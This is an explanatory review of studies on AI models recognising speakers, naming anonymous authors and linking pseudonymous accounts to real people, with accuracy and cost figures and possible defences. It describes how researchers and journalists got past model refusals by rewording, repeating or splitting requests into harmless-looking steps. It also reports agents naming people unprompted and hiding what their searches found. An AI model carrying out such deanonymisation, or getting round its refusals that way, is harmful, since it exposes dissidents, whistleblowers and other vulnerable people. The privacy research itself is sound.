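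The scoring method may understate the ability of all these models, because none of them used more than 16 different confidence values. GPT-4o's refusals may also be unreliable. It failed to give a usable answer in only 0.05% of trials in this test, but it refused nine times out of ten when Liao and colleagues gave it nearly the same task. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but the wording of the request probably matters a great deal.

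People are not very reliable at telling whether two recordings are of the same speaker either. Tang and Groh played pairs of real recordings to listeners, most of whom could not name the first speaker. When both recordings came from one person, listeners answered 31% of the time that the speakers were different. When the recordings came from two people of the same sex, age group and dialect group, listeners answered 26% of the time that the speaker was the same.

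### What fine-tuning adds

Ren, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?*, first compared ways of asking models whether two recordings came from the same speaker. Joining the recordings with a second of silence between them and asking how many speakers there were usually worked better than presenting two separate files and asking whether the speakers matched. On a test where different speakers were always of the same sex, the first method raised Kimi-Audio's accuracy from 64.0% to 70.2%. When the two recordings overlapped, every model's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance.

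The team then fine-tuned Kimi-Audio with LoRA, training 18 million parameters in a model of about 7 billion. Because the models answered in words and gave no similarity scores, the study reports accuracy instead of equal error rates:

| Test | Before | After | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 68.4% | 97.0% | 99.3% |
| Clips under 2 seconds | 53.7% | 80.9% | 78.8% |
| Clips of 2–6 seconds | 59.0% | 85.8% | 91.1% |
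| Clips over 6 seconds | 73.6% | 89.5% | 95.6% |
| Same type of scene | 60.8% | 85.1% | 93.5% |
| Different types of scene | 51.3% | 77.7% | 80.1% |

Ren and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned model beat ECAPA-TDNN, the dedicated network, by two points on the shortest clips. That test had about 1,000 pairs, so the lead could easily be due to chance. ECAPA-TDNN did better on everything else.

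The fine-tuning, which the study calls lightweight, involved few parameters but used 9 million pairs of recordings. A second experiment, on audiobook recordings, used only 280,000 pairs, and accuracy at judging the speaker rose from 62.1% to 98.9%, close to ECAPA-TDNN's 99.1%. That test was easier because audiobook recordings are clean and the study paired speakers at random.

It is hard to tell from this how much of the ability Kimi-Audio already had, because Ren and colleagues did not train a comparable model from scratch on the same pairs, as Song and Shmatikov did with faces. Kimi-Audio's encoder probably separated voices to some extent beforehand, as Whisper's does, but training on nine million examples could also have added much of the ability.

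As with faces, anyone who only wants to match voices already has a better tool in ECAPA-TDNN, which is available in a public toolkit and is far smaller than a fine-tuned audio model. The audio model is more useful to someone who wants one system to follow a conversation and track who is speaking.

### Adding a separate speaker encoder

Thebaud and colleagues also built a system with a much lower error rate. They connected ECAPA-TDNN to TinyLLaMA, a text-only language model with 1.1 billion parameters, through a single linear layer. They kept ECAPA-TDNN frozen and trained the linear layer and a LoRA adapter so that the language model would answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether two recordings came from the same speaker. The system's equal error rate on one VoxCeleb1 test was 1.03%.

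TinyLLaMA learned to read another network's measurements and put the result into words, which is not evidence of a latent ability in the language model. It can't process sound, so without ECAPA-TDNN it would have nothing to compare. ECAPA-TDNN by itself had an error rate of 0.45% on the same test, and routing its output through the language model more than doubled that rate. The result does show that someone can give a chatbot this skill with little training data. A version trained on only 600 speakers and about 12 hours of audio still reached an error rate of 2.21%.

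In *SpeakerLLM*, Nam, Heo and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with a newer speaker encoder and a small Qwen language model. Their system judged 96.1% of pairs correctly, while three general audio models scored between 54.0% and 65.2%. It could also describe a speaker's sex, probable region and pitch, and the noise in a recording. In a later version, accuracy fell to about 80% on pairs of different speakers whose sex, age and other recorded traits were compatible.

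In one comparison, the researchers froze the speaker encoder and the language model and varied only the part that connects them. A plain linear layer gave 49.1% accuracy, no better than guessing, and a more elaborate connector gave 95.6%. In both cases the encoder's embeddings could distinguish speakers, but with the plain layer the language model couldn't use them. General audio models may fail to distinguish speakers for the same reason, just as LLaVA-NEXT failed with dog breeds.

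### Restricting what the model receives

He and colleagues argue that developers should not rely on refusals alone. They propose applying the *principle of least privilege*, an old computer security rule that gives each part of a system only the access it needs for its job. A PDF reader, for example, doesn't need the microphone. An assistant that sets timers and switches lights needs only the words, so its developer could go back to transcribing the speech first. An app that teaches pronunciation also needs the sounds, but not the speaker's identity.

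For this second kind of product, the developer would have to filter the audio. He and colleagues suggest disguising the voices in the training data, so that a model never learns to connect voices with names, or removing identifying features from a recording before the language model receives it. *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026) applies the second idea to models that can listen and talk at the same time. It examines how speaker identity leaks into such a model's internal states, and adds software that disguises the voice in real time before the audio reaches the model.

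A second motive for the proposal is that a voice can influence answers to questions unrelated to identity. He and colleagues had 43 synthetic voices say the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (35%). The sample is small, and some variations of the test showed less bias or none. Still, a language model given only a transcript would have had the same input for all 43 voices.

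Training a model to refuse may be simpler than withholding the audio, but He and colleagues easily got past the refusals with their prompts. Critics could also object that image models pose similar risks and nobody proposes withholding the images. He and colleagues reply that developers can separate words from a voice more cleanly than they can separate the useful content of a picture from the identifying parts. This reply is convincing for simple voice commands but weaker for open-ended conversation, where tone often changes the meaning, and they acknowledge that nobody has systematically measured how much end-to-end models improve most products. Transcribing first also protects the user only from the language model, because the speech recogniser still processes the voice and the provider may still store the recording.

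Some products, however, need to know who is speaking to protect privacy. Suppose one member of a household tells a shared assistant about a medical appointment and another later asks about it. An assistant that can't tell them apart has to share the information with both or with neither. *VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with dialogues in which a speaker tells the assistant a secret and asks it not to tell anyone else. Either the same speaker or a different one then asks for the secret.

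On the English version of this test, Kimi-Audio decided correctly 49.6% of the time, about the same as chance, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 76.1% of the time. Kimi-Audio correctly answered 91.9% of ordinary questions about what an earlier speaker had said, so it could follow the conversation. The researchers then fine-tuned its audio encoder and connecting layers on more than 4,000 hours of synthetic dialogue, mixed with general speech tasks, and its accuracy on the test rose to 83.9%. On a smaller set of real recordings by 18 volunteers, the fine-tuned model scored 87.7%.

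A text-only model that received a correct label for each speaker scored even higher on the main test, at 88.4%. This suggests a compromise in which a small, separate component would compare voices and give the language model only a label such as "speaker A". The label would show whether the same person was asking, and withholding the voice itself would fit the principle of least privilege.

Wang and colleagues object to relying on an outside voice check. They say that checking the voice at each turn, as Siri does, requires everyone to register beforehand, and that strict separation between users would spoil a shared assistant. Temporary labels might avoid both problems, but the component would still have to store something about each voice for as long as the secret needed protecting. It would also have to distinguish family members, whose voices are often alike. When Wang and colleagues gave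 the second speaker a voice similar to the first speaker's, their fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 77.5%.

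## Naming the author of a single text

A language model can sometimes name the writer of an unsigned text without other writing samples to compare, because it learned about that writer in training. Developers train these models to predict the next word in huge collections of text, much of it labeled with the author's name. Learning a prolific blogger's subjects and habits helps a model predict what that blogger will write. Training therefore probably teaches the model to associate names with ways of writing, much as training on captioned images taught CLIP to associate names with faces.

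*Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing* describes an early example. The writer Kelsey Piper gave 125 words of an unpublished essay to Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote them, and the model listed her as the most likely author. One success with a well-known writer is weak evidence of how often this works. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) measured the success rate on 18,677 texts.

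### One text and a plain question

Each model received a single text and a prompt to name the author as precisely as possible, even when unsure. It had to list clues with quotations, weigh them, and give a name and a confidence between 0 and 1. It had no web access, candidate list or samples of anyone's writing. By contrast, the systems in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) match accounts through search. Because a prompt alone brings out the ability, the ability must already be in the weights.

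The researchers first removed direct clues such as bylines and affiliations. They left out Reddit comments that contained any form of the username, but kept self-citations in papers and reviews. They also sent nearly all requests through programming interfaces instead of chat apps. In an early run through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the model had quoted the account holder's email address when naming the author of a text that person had written.

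### Ruling out memorised answers

If a text and its author's name appeared together in the training data, a model could recall the answer without recognising the writer. The study guarded against this in two ways.

Most of the texts were private. They included 15,136 reviews by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, which never published the reviews or revealed who wrote them. One of the researchers, Hal Daumé III, had helped run the conference's review process. He did all the tests on these reviews himself and did not share the reviews with his coauthors. Six volunteers, four of them researchers on the study, contributed a further 398 reviews of their own.

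The other texts were public journal reviews, research papers, stories and Reddit comments. They all appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model can't have trained on them. Claude Fable 5.2 may have, because it came out about ten days after the team finished collecting the texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but the researchers note that such dates generally don't cover the later stages of training. Memorisation still can't explain Opus 5.5's results, or Fable 5.2's results on the private reviews.

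### Accuracy by model and kind of text

The table shows how often each model named the right person. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is the only open-weight model.

| Kind of text | Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Volunteers' reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
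| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |
| Research papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
| Stories | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |

The scoring affects some of these figures. For papers, naming any one coauthor counted as correct. For the ICML reviews, the team accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and requiring an exact match lowers Fable 5.2's accuracy to 50.2%. The figures for public reviews are low partly because many of those reviews appear to be AI-written. A detector labelled about half of them that way, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of these and 39% of the rest.

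Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5 and named nearly twice as many Reddit users. Its higher reasoning setting explains little of the difference. When both used the high setting on accounts at least slightly familiar to them, Fable 5.2 got 70% right and Opus 5.5 got 56%.

DeepSeek's low scores suggest that the ability is still mostly confined to hosted models, whose providers can restrict it. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is not the strongest open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro did clearly better on the study's separate test of telling AI writing from human writing, but the team did not test it on naming people.

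In the study, Fable 5.2 named the user behind 31% of all the Reddit comments, and behind 69% of those by people who had posted or commented more than 500 times in the same subreddit (a Reddit discussion group) over a year. The higher figure covers only 165 comments. Accuracy was 54% for users with 201 to 500 contributions, 33% for those with 51 to 200, 13% for those with 1 to 50, and 2% for those with none.

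The 31% was measured on comments of at least 200 words from 32 subreddits chosen because long posts are common there, so it doesn't describe an average Reddit comment. Very active users also contributed more of the comments, and giving each user equal weight lowers the figure to 24%. Accuracy varied by subject, from 79% in a subreddit about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may collect more text about programming because it helps their models write code.

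### Why confidence matters more than the average

Someone trying to unmask writers can act on only the model's more confident answers. Fable 5.2 named the right author for 27% of the public texts. It stated a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were right. Acting on only those answers would therefore give a precision of 87% and a recall of about 22%. This would keep four-fifths of the right names, because the answers below the threshold were right only about 7% of the time.

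Other models' confidence was less useful. At the same threshold, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 53%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave a confidence of 25% or more for 72% of the texts and was right on 7% of those.

Running the model several times on the same text also helps to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The team ran Fable 5.2 five times on each of the Reddit comments. It gave the same name all five times for 404 comments, and that name was correct for 310 of them (77%).

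As with searches of face galleries, precision depends on how many of the texts come from people the model can recognise. Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 25% confidence for about 3% of the public texts. If someone ran it on 10,000 anonymous comments, 100 of them from people it could recognise, the same error rate would produce about 300 wrong names and at most 100 right ones. A stricter threshold would help, since only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence. Still, an employer who ran every anonymous complaint through the model could accuse innocent people.

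### Familiarity and who is exposed

The researchers also gave each model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. These ratings predicted well whether the model could identify that person's writing. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named none of the reviewers it rated 0, but it named the correct reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3. On Reddit, the ratings were a better predictor than posting activity of which accounts Opus 5.5 could identify.

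Familiarity probably predicts identification because both tasks draw on the same memory. To rate familiarity, the model starts with a name and recalls what it knows about the writer, and to identify an author, it starts with the writing and recalls the name. An imitation test supports this explanation. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the subreddit, and then tried to name the "author" of each comment. It named the imitated user at least once for 45% of the 166 users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, and for none of the 149 who met neither condition. Because the same model wrote and judged the imitations, the test doesn't show that they would fool a human reader.

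The evidence so far suggests that models can name the author of a story mainly when that author is well known. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads, 14 of the 28 by writers with 1,000 to 10,000, and 3 of the 71 by writers with no Goodreads profile. Opus 5.5 named the author of none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. These results support a narrower claim than the "impending end of anonymous writing" that Weinberg (2026) told philosophers about in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*.

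The pattern is similar for reviewers, with Opus 5.5 correctly naming the reviewer for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior volunteers and 23% of those by the other four. Machine learning researchers may be unusually easy to identify because they publish many papers that are free to read online. The ICML results are therefore a poor guide to how well the models would identify people such as nurses or civil servants.

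A model can still identify an author whose account it rates as unfamiliar. More than half of Gemini 4 Argon's correct answers on Reddit were for accounts it had rated below the middle of the scale. Longer reasoning also helps models identify less familiar accounts. For accounts only slightly familiar to Fable 5.2, raising its reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased accuracy from 8% to 38%, though this group contained only 19 accounts. For very familiar accounts, accuracy stayed near 90% at every setting.

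A list of possible authors makes identification easier still. ICML publishes its reviewers' names, so the author of a rejected paper could give the model that list. When the team did this for 2,000 of the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. The model therefore identified the right person for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was listed.

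### Style and subject matter

A model can recognise an author by how they write or by what they write about. For research papers, much of the success comes from subject matter. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only five keywords about each of 34 new papers and asked for two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time. This rose to 53% when it was given the title and abstract, and to 76% when it was given the full text and asked directly who wrote it. The last increase isn't necessarily due to style, because the full text also contains the authors' methods and citations of their own earlier work.

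The subject of a reviewed paper reveals much less about the reviewer than the review does. Opus 5.5 guessed the right reviewer 2% of the time from the paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review itself. But a review contains more than style, because reviewers reveal their own interests and some cite their own papers. Fable 5.2 named 80% of the reviewers who cited their own papers and 17% of those who did not.

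The models' explanations usually mention both kinds of evidence. For one review it attributed correctly, Fable 5.2 noted that the reviewer described themselves as a wellbeing researcher and made a specialist argument about economic growth and happiness. It then used British spelling and slightly non-native grammar to rule out most of the remaining candidates. For a new story by Joyce Carol Oates, it cited fragmentary sentences and a menacing theme. These explanations are suggestive, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the answers.

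In double-blind review, reviewers and authors don't know each other's identities. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, tested whether models could identify a paper's author from little more than its subject matter. They gave two older open-weight models a paper's title and abstract and the names of five possible authors, one of whom had written it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. When the other four worked in unrelated fields, Qwen2.5-72B picked the right person 69% of the time. When all five worked on similar topics, it was right 42% of the time, probably because it recognised finer differences in the problems they study, although even an abstract carries some of its author's style.

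Twenty graduate researchers did the same task with similar candidates and were right only 11% of the time. Gloire and Mitra describe the model's result as a nearly fourfold improvement, but the human result is suspiciously low. The participants ranked the real author last in 39% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They may have favoured names they recognised, or the scoring may have treated ties unfavourably. They made only 100 judgments in total. A safer claim is that the model did about twice as well as guessing. Experienced reviewers in a small field might do much better than these participants.

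Gloire and Mitra also conclude that prominence makes little difference, which seems to conflict with the findings on familiarity. They measured how often the model's shortlist, which averaged about two of the five candidates, included the real author. The rate was 54% for the most published coauthor of each paper and 52% for the least published. Picking two names at random would succeed 40% of the time, so the model had only a small advantage in either case, and a test like this could easily miss an effect of prominence. The model was also given the candidates' names, so it didn't have to produce them itself, which is the hardest part of the task when the author is obscure.

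Zhang and Zhang (2026) focused on style in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*. Their system, built around OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, first looks for people who may have written a news article, then compares the article with samples of their work. It gives the language model the texts along with stylometric statistics, which measure writing habits such as sentence length, punctuation and range of vocabulary.

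When the system had to find candidates through web search and the model's own knowledge, the real author was on its list of 20 just 1.2% of the time, and it never named the right person. With a prepared database of journalists and their articles, the real author was on the list 78% of the time, but the system ranked them first for just 7.8% of articles. It did better when it only had to decide whether a particular journalist had written an article. With 500 samples of the journalist's work, it achieved a combined precision and recall score of 0.83, compared with 0.68 without the statistics.

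Measuring style therefore seems more useful for checking a suspect than for finding one among thousands. The models that Desai and colleagues tested can propose a suspect from memory. However, comparing the two studies directly would be unfair because they used different generations of models and different kinds of writing.

### Rewriting a text to hide its author

Desai and colleagues tested whether AI paraphrasing protects writers. They asked Gemini 4 Argon to write two new versions of each text, making the style harder to recognise while keeping the content and meaning the same. The table gives Opus 5.5's accuracy on the original texts and its average accuracy on the two new versions.

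| Kind of text | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Public journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% |

Rewriting worked best on the volunteers' reviews, where it removed more than 60% of the right answers, and worst on papers, where it removed about 10%. This fits the earlier evidence that a paper's subject matter reveals who wrote it, since a paraphrase that keeps the meaning must also keep the subject. Rewriting also gave well-known writers little protection. For 34 stories by writers very familiar to Opus 5.5, the model named the right author for 32 before rewriting and for an average of 27.5 afterwards. The team did not test Fable 5.2 on the rewritten texts, so the protection against the strongest model is unknown.

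Zhang and Zhang got better protection by specifying what the rewriting model should change. Their system lists the features that pointed to the author, such as favourite technical terms or unusual sentence structures, and turns them into instructions. Without a defence, the real author was among the system's top three names for 15.6% of articles. Plain paraphrasing reduced this to 3.5%, and guided rewriting to 1.2%. These figures may be optimistic, because the same system produced the instructions and tested the rewritten articles. Another model might identify authors from clues that this one missed.

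A writer could instead delete old posts, but this doesn't change models already trained on them. At best, it would keep the posts out of the training data for later models. A writer who uses a model to rewrite the text gives up their personal style and, unless the model runs on their own computer, has to send the sensitive text to an AI company.

### How often models refuse

The models rarely refused to name an author when prompted through the programming interface. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused most often, but still for fewer than 2% of the texts. The team also ran Fable 5.2 on a sample of 500 Reddit comments that included extra comments by familiar users. They used the study's detailed prompt and a short one that asked only which user had written the comment. They sent each prompt through the programming interface and through Claude Code, with Claude Code's tools turned off and its standing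 instructions replaced by the study's.

| Prompt | Route | Refused | Gave a name | Right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Claude Code | 443 | 34 | 22 |
| Short | Programming interface | 77 | 296 | 157 |
| Detailed | Claude Code | 199 | 291 | 145 |
| Detailed | Programming interface | 16 | 480 | 181 |

The same model named the right user for 22 to 181 of the 500 comments, depending on the prompt and the route. As with GPT-4o and voices, a high refusal rate can hide a strong ability. The researchers don't explain why the route matters so much, and they didn't measure refusals in the chat apps that most people use.

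When Fable 5.2 refused, it most often cited the harm of naming the wrong person and mentioned privacy much less often. If that reasoning drives the refusals, a more accurate model might refuse less, even though correctly naming someone who depends on anonymity, such as a whistleblower, can do them more damage than a wrong guess.

The team told Anthropic and OpenAI about its findings before publication. The results through Claude Code suggest that providers could make models refuse far more often. Filtering requests by their wording would be harder. Zhang and Zhang found that GPT-4.1 usually rejected an explicit request to deanonymise an author but often complied when asked to compare the article's style with that of known authors.

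## Linking pseudonymous accounts to people

People who post under a pseudonym often leave hundreds of comments over several years. Together, these comments can reveal a city, a profession, a degree and a hobby, even if each one reveals little, and very few people share all four. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* showed that a model can name some writers from memory. Lermen and colleagues tested methods that look for matching profiles and can therefore also identify people the model has memorised nothing about. These methods rely on summarising, searching and comparing, which are among the most common uses of a language model.

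### The Netflix Prize attack

In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by about 480,000 subscribers for a competition to improve its recommendations. It removed the names but left the ratings and dates. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find the rest.

"Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets" (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes an algorithm for finding a person's record in Netflix's anonymized ratings data. The algorithm scores every record by how well it fits the ratings an attacker already knows, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the highest-scoring record only if that record scores well above the second-best. With eight known ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and dates accurate to within two weeks, an attacker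 could single out 99% of records. To attach names to records, the researchers compared the data with the public profiles of a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found very strong matches for two of them.

The attack needs data already arranged as films, scores and dates. Forum posts have no such structure, so a human used to have to read them to link them to a person.

### The four stages

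Lermen and colleagues kept the outline of the Netflix attack and adapted it to ordinary text:

1. **Extract.** A language model reads an account's posts and summarises what they reveal about the person.
2. **Search.** Another model turns each summary into an embedding, and software finds the candidates with the most similar embeddings.
3. **Reason.** A language model reads the shortlist and picks the likeliest candidate or none. A stronger model may then check that choice.
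4. **Calibrate.** The system estimates how likely each match is to be right and drops those below a threshold.

The Netflix attack had no equivalent of the third stage and could only return the record with the highest score.

In the main test, the researchers started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The table shows recall at two levels of precision.

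| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99% precision, the reasoning stage adds about 41 of the 45 percentage points of recall. At 90% precision, search alone achieves about half of the final recall. Search often ranks the right account near the top, but similarity is a poor guide to whether the top account is correct. The reasoning model also supplies the confidence score, so part of its contribution comes from giving no answer when confidence is low.

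The 45.1% figure is uncertain. It represents 445 right answers and at most four wrong ones, so one or two more confident mistakes could lower it considerably. In the paper's separate test of different pool sizes, the figure for the full pool was 33.0% at the same precision.

The Netflix attack was also a weak baseline here because its input was a list of 332 attributes, such as employers and programming languages. A test on Reddit film discussions suited it better, since a language model first converted the posts into films, dates and estimated ratings. The Netflix attack still identified almost nobody at 99% precision, while the new method identified 2.8% of people. At 90% precision, the new method's recall rose from 3.1% for people who had discussed one film in both sets of posts to 48.1% for those who had discussed ten or more.

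The researchers also tried a simpler approach. They gave an AI agent with web search a summary of an account and asked it to find the owner's name. The agent named 226 of 338 Hacker News users (67%) and gave the wrong name for 25, so its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. On Reddit, the agent named 13 of 25 academics, at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who discussed software careers, at 90% precision.

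### How the researchers knew the right answers

The researchers chose Hacker News users who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, because unmasking people who want to stay anonymous would be unethical and they would have had no way to check whether the identifications were correct. They used a language model to remove names, web addresses and other direct identifiers. Details such as universities, cities and the names of colleagues remained.

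People who link to their CV have little reason to hide identifying details, so they are probably easier to find than someone with a secret. A reader raised this objection in reply to a blog post by Lermen and colleagues, who accept in their paper that their recall figures may be too high.

Splitting one account into two avoids testing only people who reveal their names. The researchers divided the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later set, at least a year apart, and placed the later sets among 10,000 candidates. The full method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision. However, two halves of one account are probably more alike than a person's public account and a secret one.

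Lermen and colleagues argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to real accounts even if recall doesn't. But if recall fell, precision would fall too. If the agent correctly identified only 34 of 338 users who were more careful, and still made 25 wrong guesses, its precision would drop from 90% to 58%.

As with face galleries, precision also depends on how many of the accounts have a match at all:

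$$\text{Precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi (T + M) + (1-\pi) F}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of accounts that have a match among the candidates. Of those accounts, $T$ is the share that the method matches to the right person, and $M$ is the share it matches to the wrong person. $F$ is the share of accounts without a match for which the method gives a name.

The paper estimates that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, the method would find 9% of the matches at 90% precision. That requires a false-positive rate $F$ of no more than about one in a million. The test included only 5,000 accounts without a match, too few to establish a rate that low even if the method made no mistakes on them. If the true rate were one in 5,000, precision would be about 4%.

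### The Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

The best evidence about real anonymous people comes from interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work, and had redacted some identifying details.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to find 24 scientists whose transcripts described published work, then had an agent search the web for that work. The agent was very confident in its matches for seven transcripts, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Some of the six transcripts described a thesis, which has a single author, while a paper with several authors may only narrow the search. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

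Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 of the scientists' transcripts, and it gave 11 names. The team judged nine correct and did not count the other two, because parts of those transcripts contradicted the named person's academic profile. The paper describes this as 50% more matches than Li found, but the team also tried more transcripts, and its success rate of 27% was close to Li's 25%.

Two later studies used the same interviews. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, used a different agent to identify six scientists, but they can't tell whether these are the same six Li found. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all 1,250 transcripts and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. None of these researchers had the participants' real names, so every count depends on their judgment.

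Being identified could hurt the participants. Some had criticised colleagues or doubted their own technical skills, and others had described uses of AI that might break their institution's rules. Li told Anthropic about the problem the day after the release and suggested withdrawing the transcripts and asking for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". However, the script for the general workforce interviews had assured participants that their answers would not be attributed to them personally. By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing else.

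To test the attack with known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person for 47% to 48% of the interviews. When the search results included a page naming the person, the models were right 91% of the time, so the hard part was finding that page. Three open-weight models named 15% to 28% of the people from memory, without searching.

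The success rate for the synthetic interviews was far higher than the 3.4% for the real ones. But the people behind the synthetic interviews had all publicised themselves online, and the search of the real interviews used a smaller model and counted only verified matches. The risk for an ordinary interview participant is probably between the two rates.

### Why each step looks harmless

The skills used to link pseudonymous accounts to people also have ordinary uses. A recruiter might summarise someone's posts, a search engine compares embeddings, and a company merging two customer lists matches records that belong to the same person. A provider that refused all such requests would lose much of its business. Testing a model on any one of these skills would also reveal little about the risk, because identification comes from combining them.

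The steps can also run on different companies' models. In the LinkedIn test, Lermen and colleagues used embeddings from Google, a model from xAI to choose a candidate and one from OpenAI to check the choice. None of the three companies could have seen the whole process in its own records.

Li got around the models' safeguards by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks. Lermen and colleagues did not need to divide it this way for the interviews. Their agents sometimes refused, but small changes to the prompt prevented this.

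Models can also identify people when nobody has asked them to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables of customer or employee records, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 pointed out the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. A filter for malicious requests would not flag the question.

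An instruction to protect privacy reduced Claude 4.5's identification rate from 77% to 7%, while its task completion rate fell only from 97% to 92%. When the user asked it to find a particular person in the anonymous records, the same instruction reduced task completion from 99% to 45%. Some of that drop is unavoidable because finding the person was part of the task.

Wen and Li found that a similar instruction can also hide what a model has done. In tests on 143 synthetic interviews that at least one model had already solved, the instruction lowered average accuracy from 75% to 22%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped naming anyone. But Gemini's searches still retrieved the person's name for 62% of the interviews. Across all the models, 58% of the answers that withheld a name still described the person in detail. Anyone who can read the agent's search results, such as a user running an open-weight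 model, may be able to identify the person even if the final answer doesn't.

### Falling cost

Lermen and colleagues argue that language models use clues an investigator would also notice, and that the main change is how much less effort the work takes. They do not claim that the models are better than skilled investigators. They estimate that an agent does in minutes what could take a person hours, but they did not have investigators attempt the same cases.

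If an investigator needs three hours per account, 10,000 accounts would take about 15 years of full-time work, so only important targets would be worth the effort. At $1 to $4 per account, the agent could do the same work for $10,000 to $40,000. A gang of scammers or a government looking for dissidents could afford that, and wouldn't have to choose its targets in advance.

Linking records to people also takes less expertise than it used to. Ko and colleagues repeated the Netflix attack on samples of 1,000 subscribers, giving agents plain instructions and no ready-made algorithm. With only two approximate ratings, GPT-5 found the right record 79% of the time. The original method found it 56% or 60% of the time, depending on how much error in the dates it allowed. The 60% figure is the fairer comparison because that setting matched the errors in the test. Claude 4.5 found the right record only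 53% of the time, so not every strong model outperformed the original method.

By autumn 2026 a consumer product had a similar ability. Antipov (2026), in *Цукерберг собрал идеальный комбайн для деанона, назвав новинку умным помощником*, describes how journalists tested Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, for two days. They asked it to find members of vulnerable groups, such as Iranian dissidents and women who had written about ordering abortion pills in states that ban them. Muse returned 10 to 100 accounts per request and sometimes added a real name or employer. Once, it linked several pseudonymous accounts to the same owner.

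Muse sometimes refused, but it answered after the request was slightly reworded or, in several tests, just repeated. The article gives no overall success rate, so it shows only that such searches can work. Muse has an advantage over most assistants because it can search posts on Facebook and Instagram.

### What might help

Lermen and colleagues think the most effective short-term measure is for platforms to limit bulk access to user data and detect automated scraping. This would hinder anyone who needs tens of thousands of profiles to compare, but would do much less to stop an agent investigating one account through ordinary web searches.

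They also suggest that AI providers monitor accounts for misuse and train models to refuse, but they are pessimistic about both because the separate steps resemble normal use. Neither measure covers open-weight models, which were used in two of the five best configurations in Wen and Li's test.

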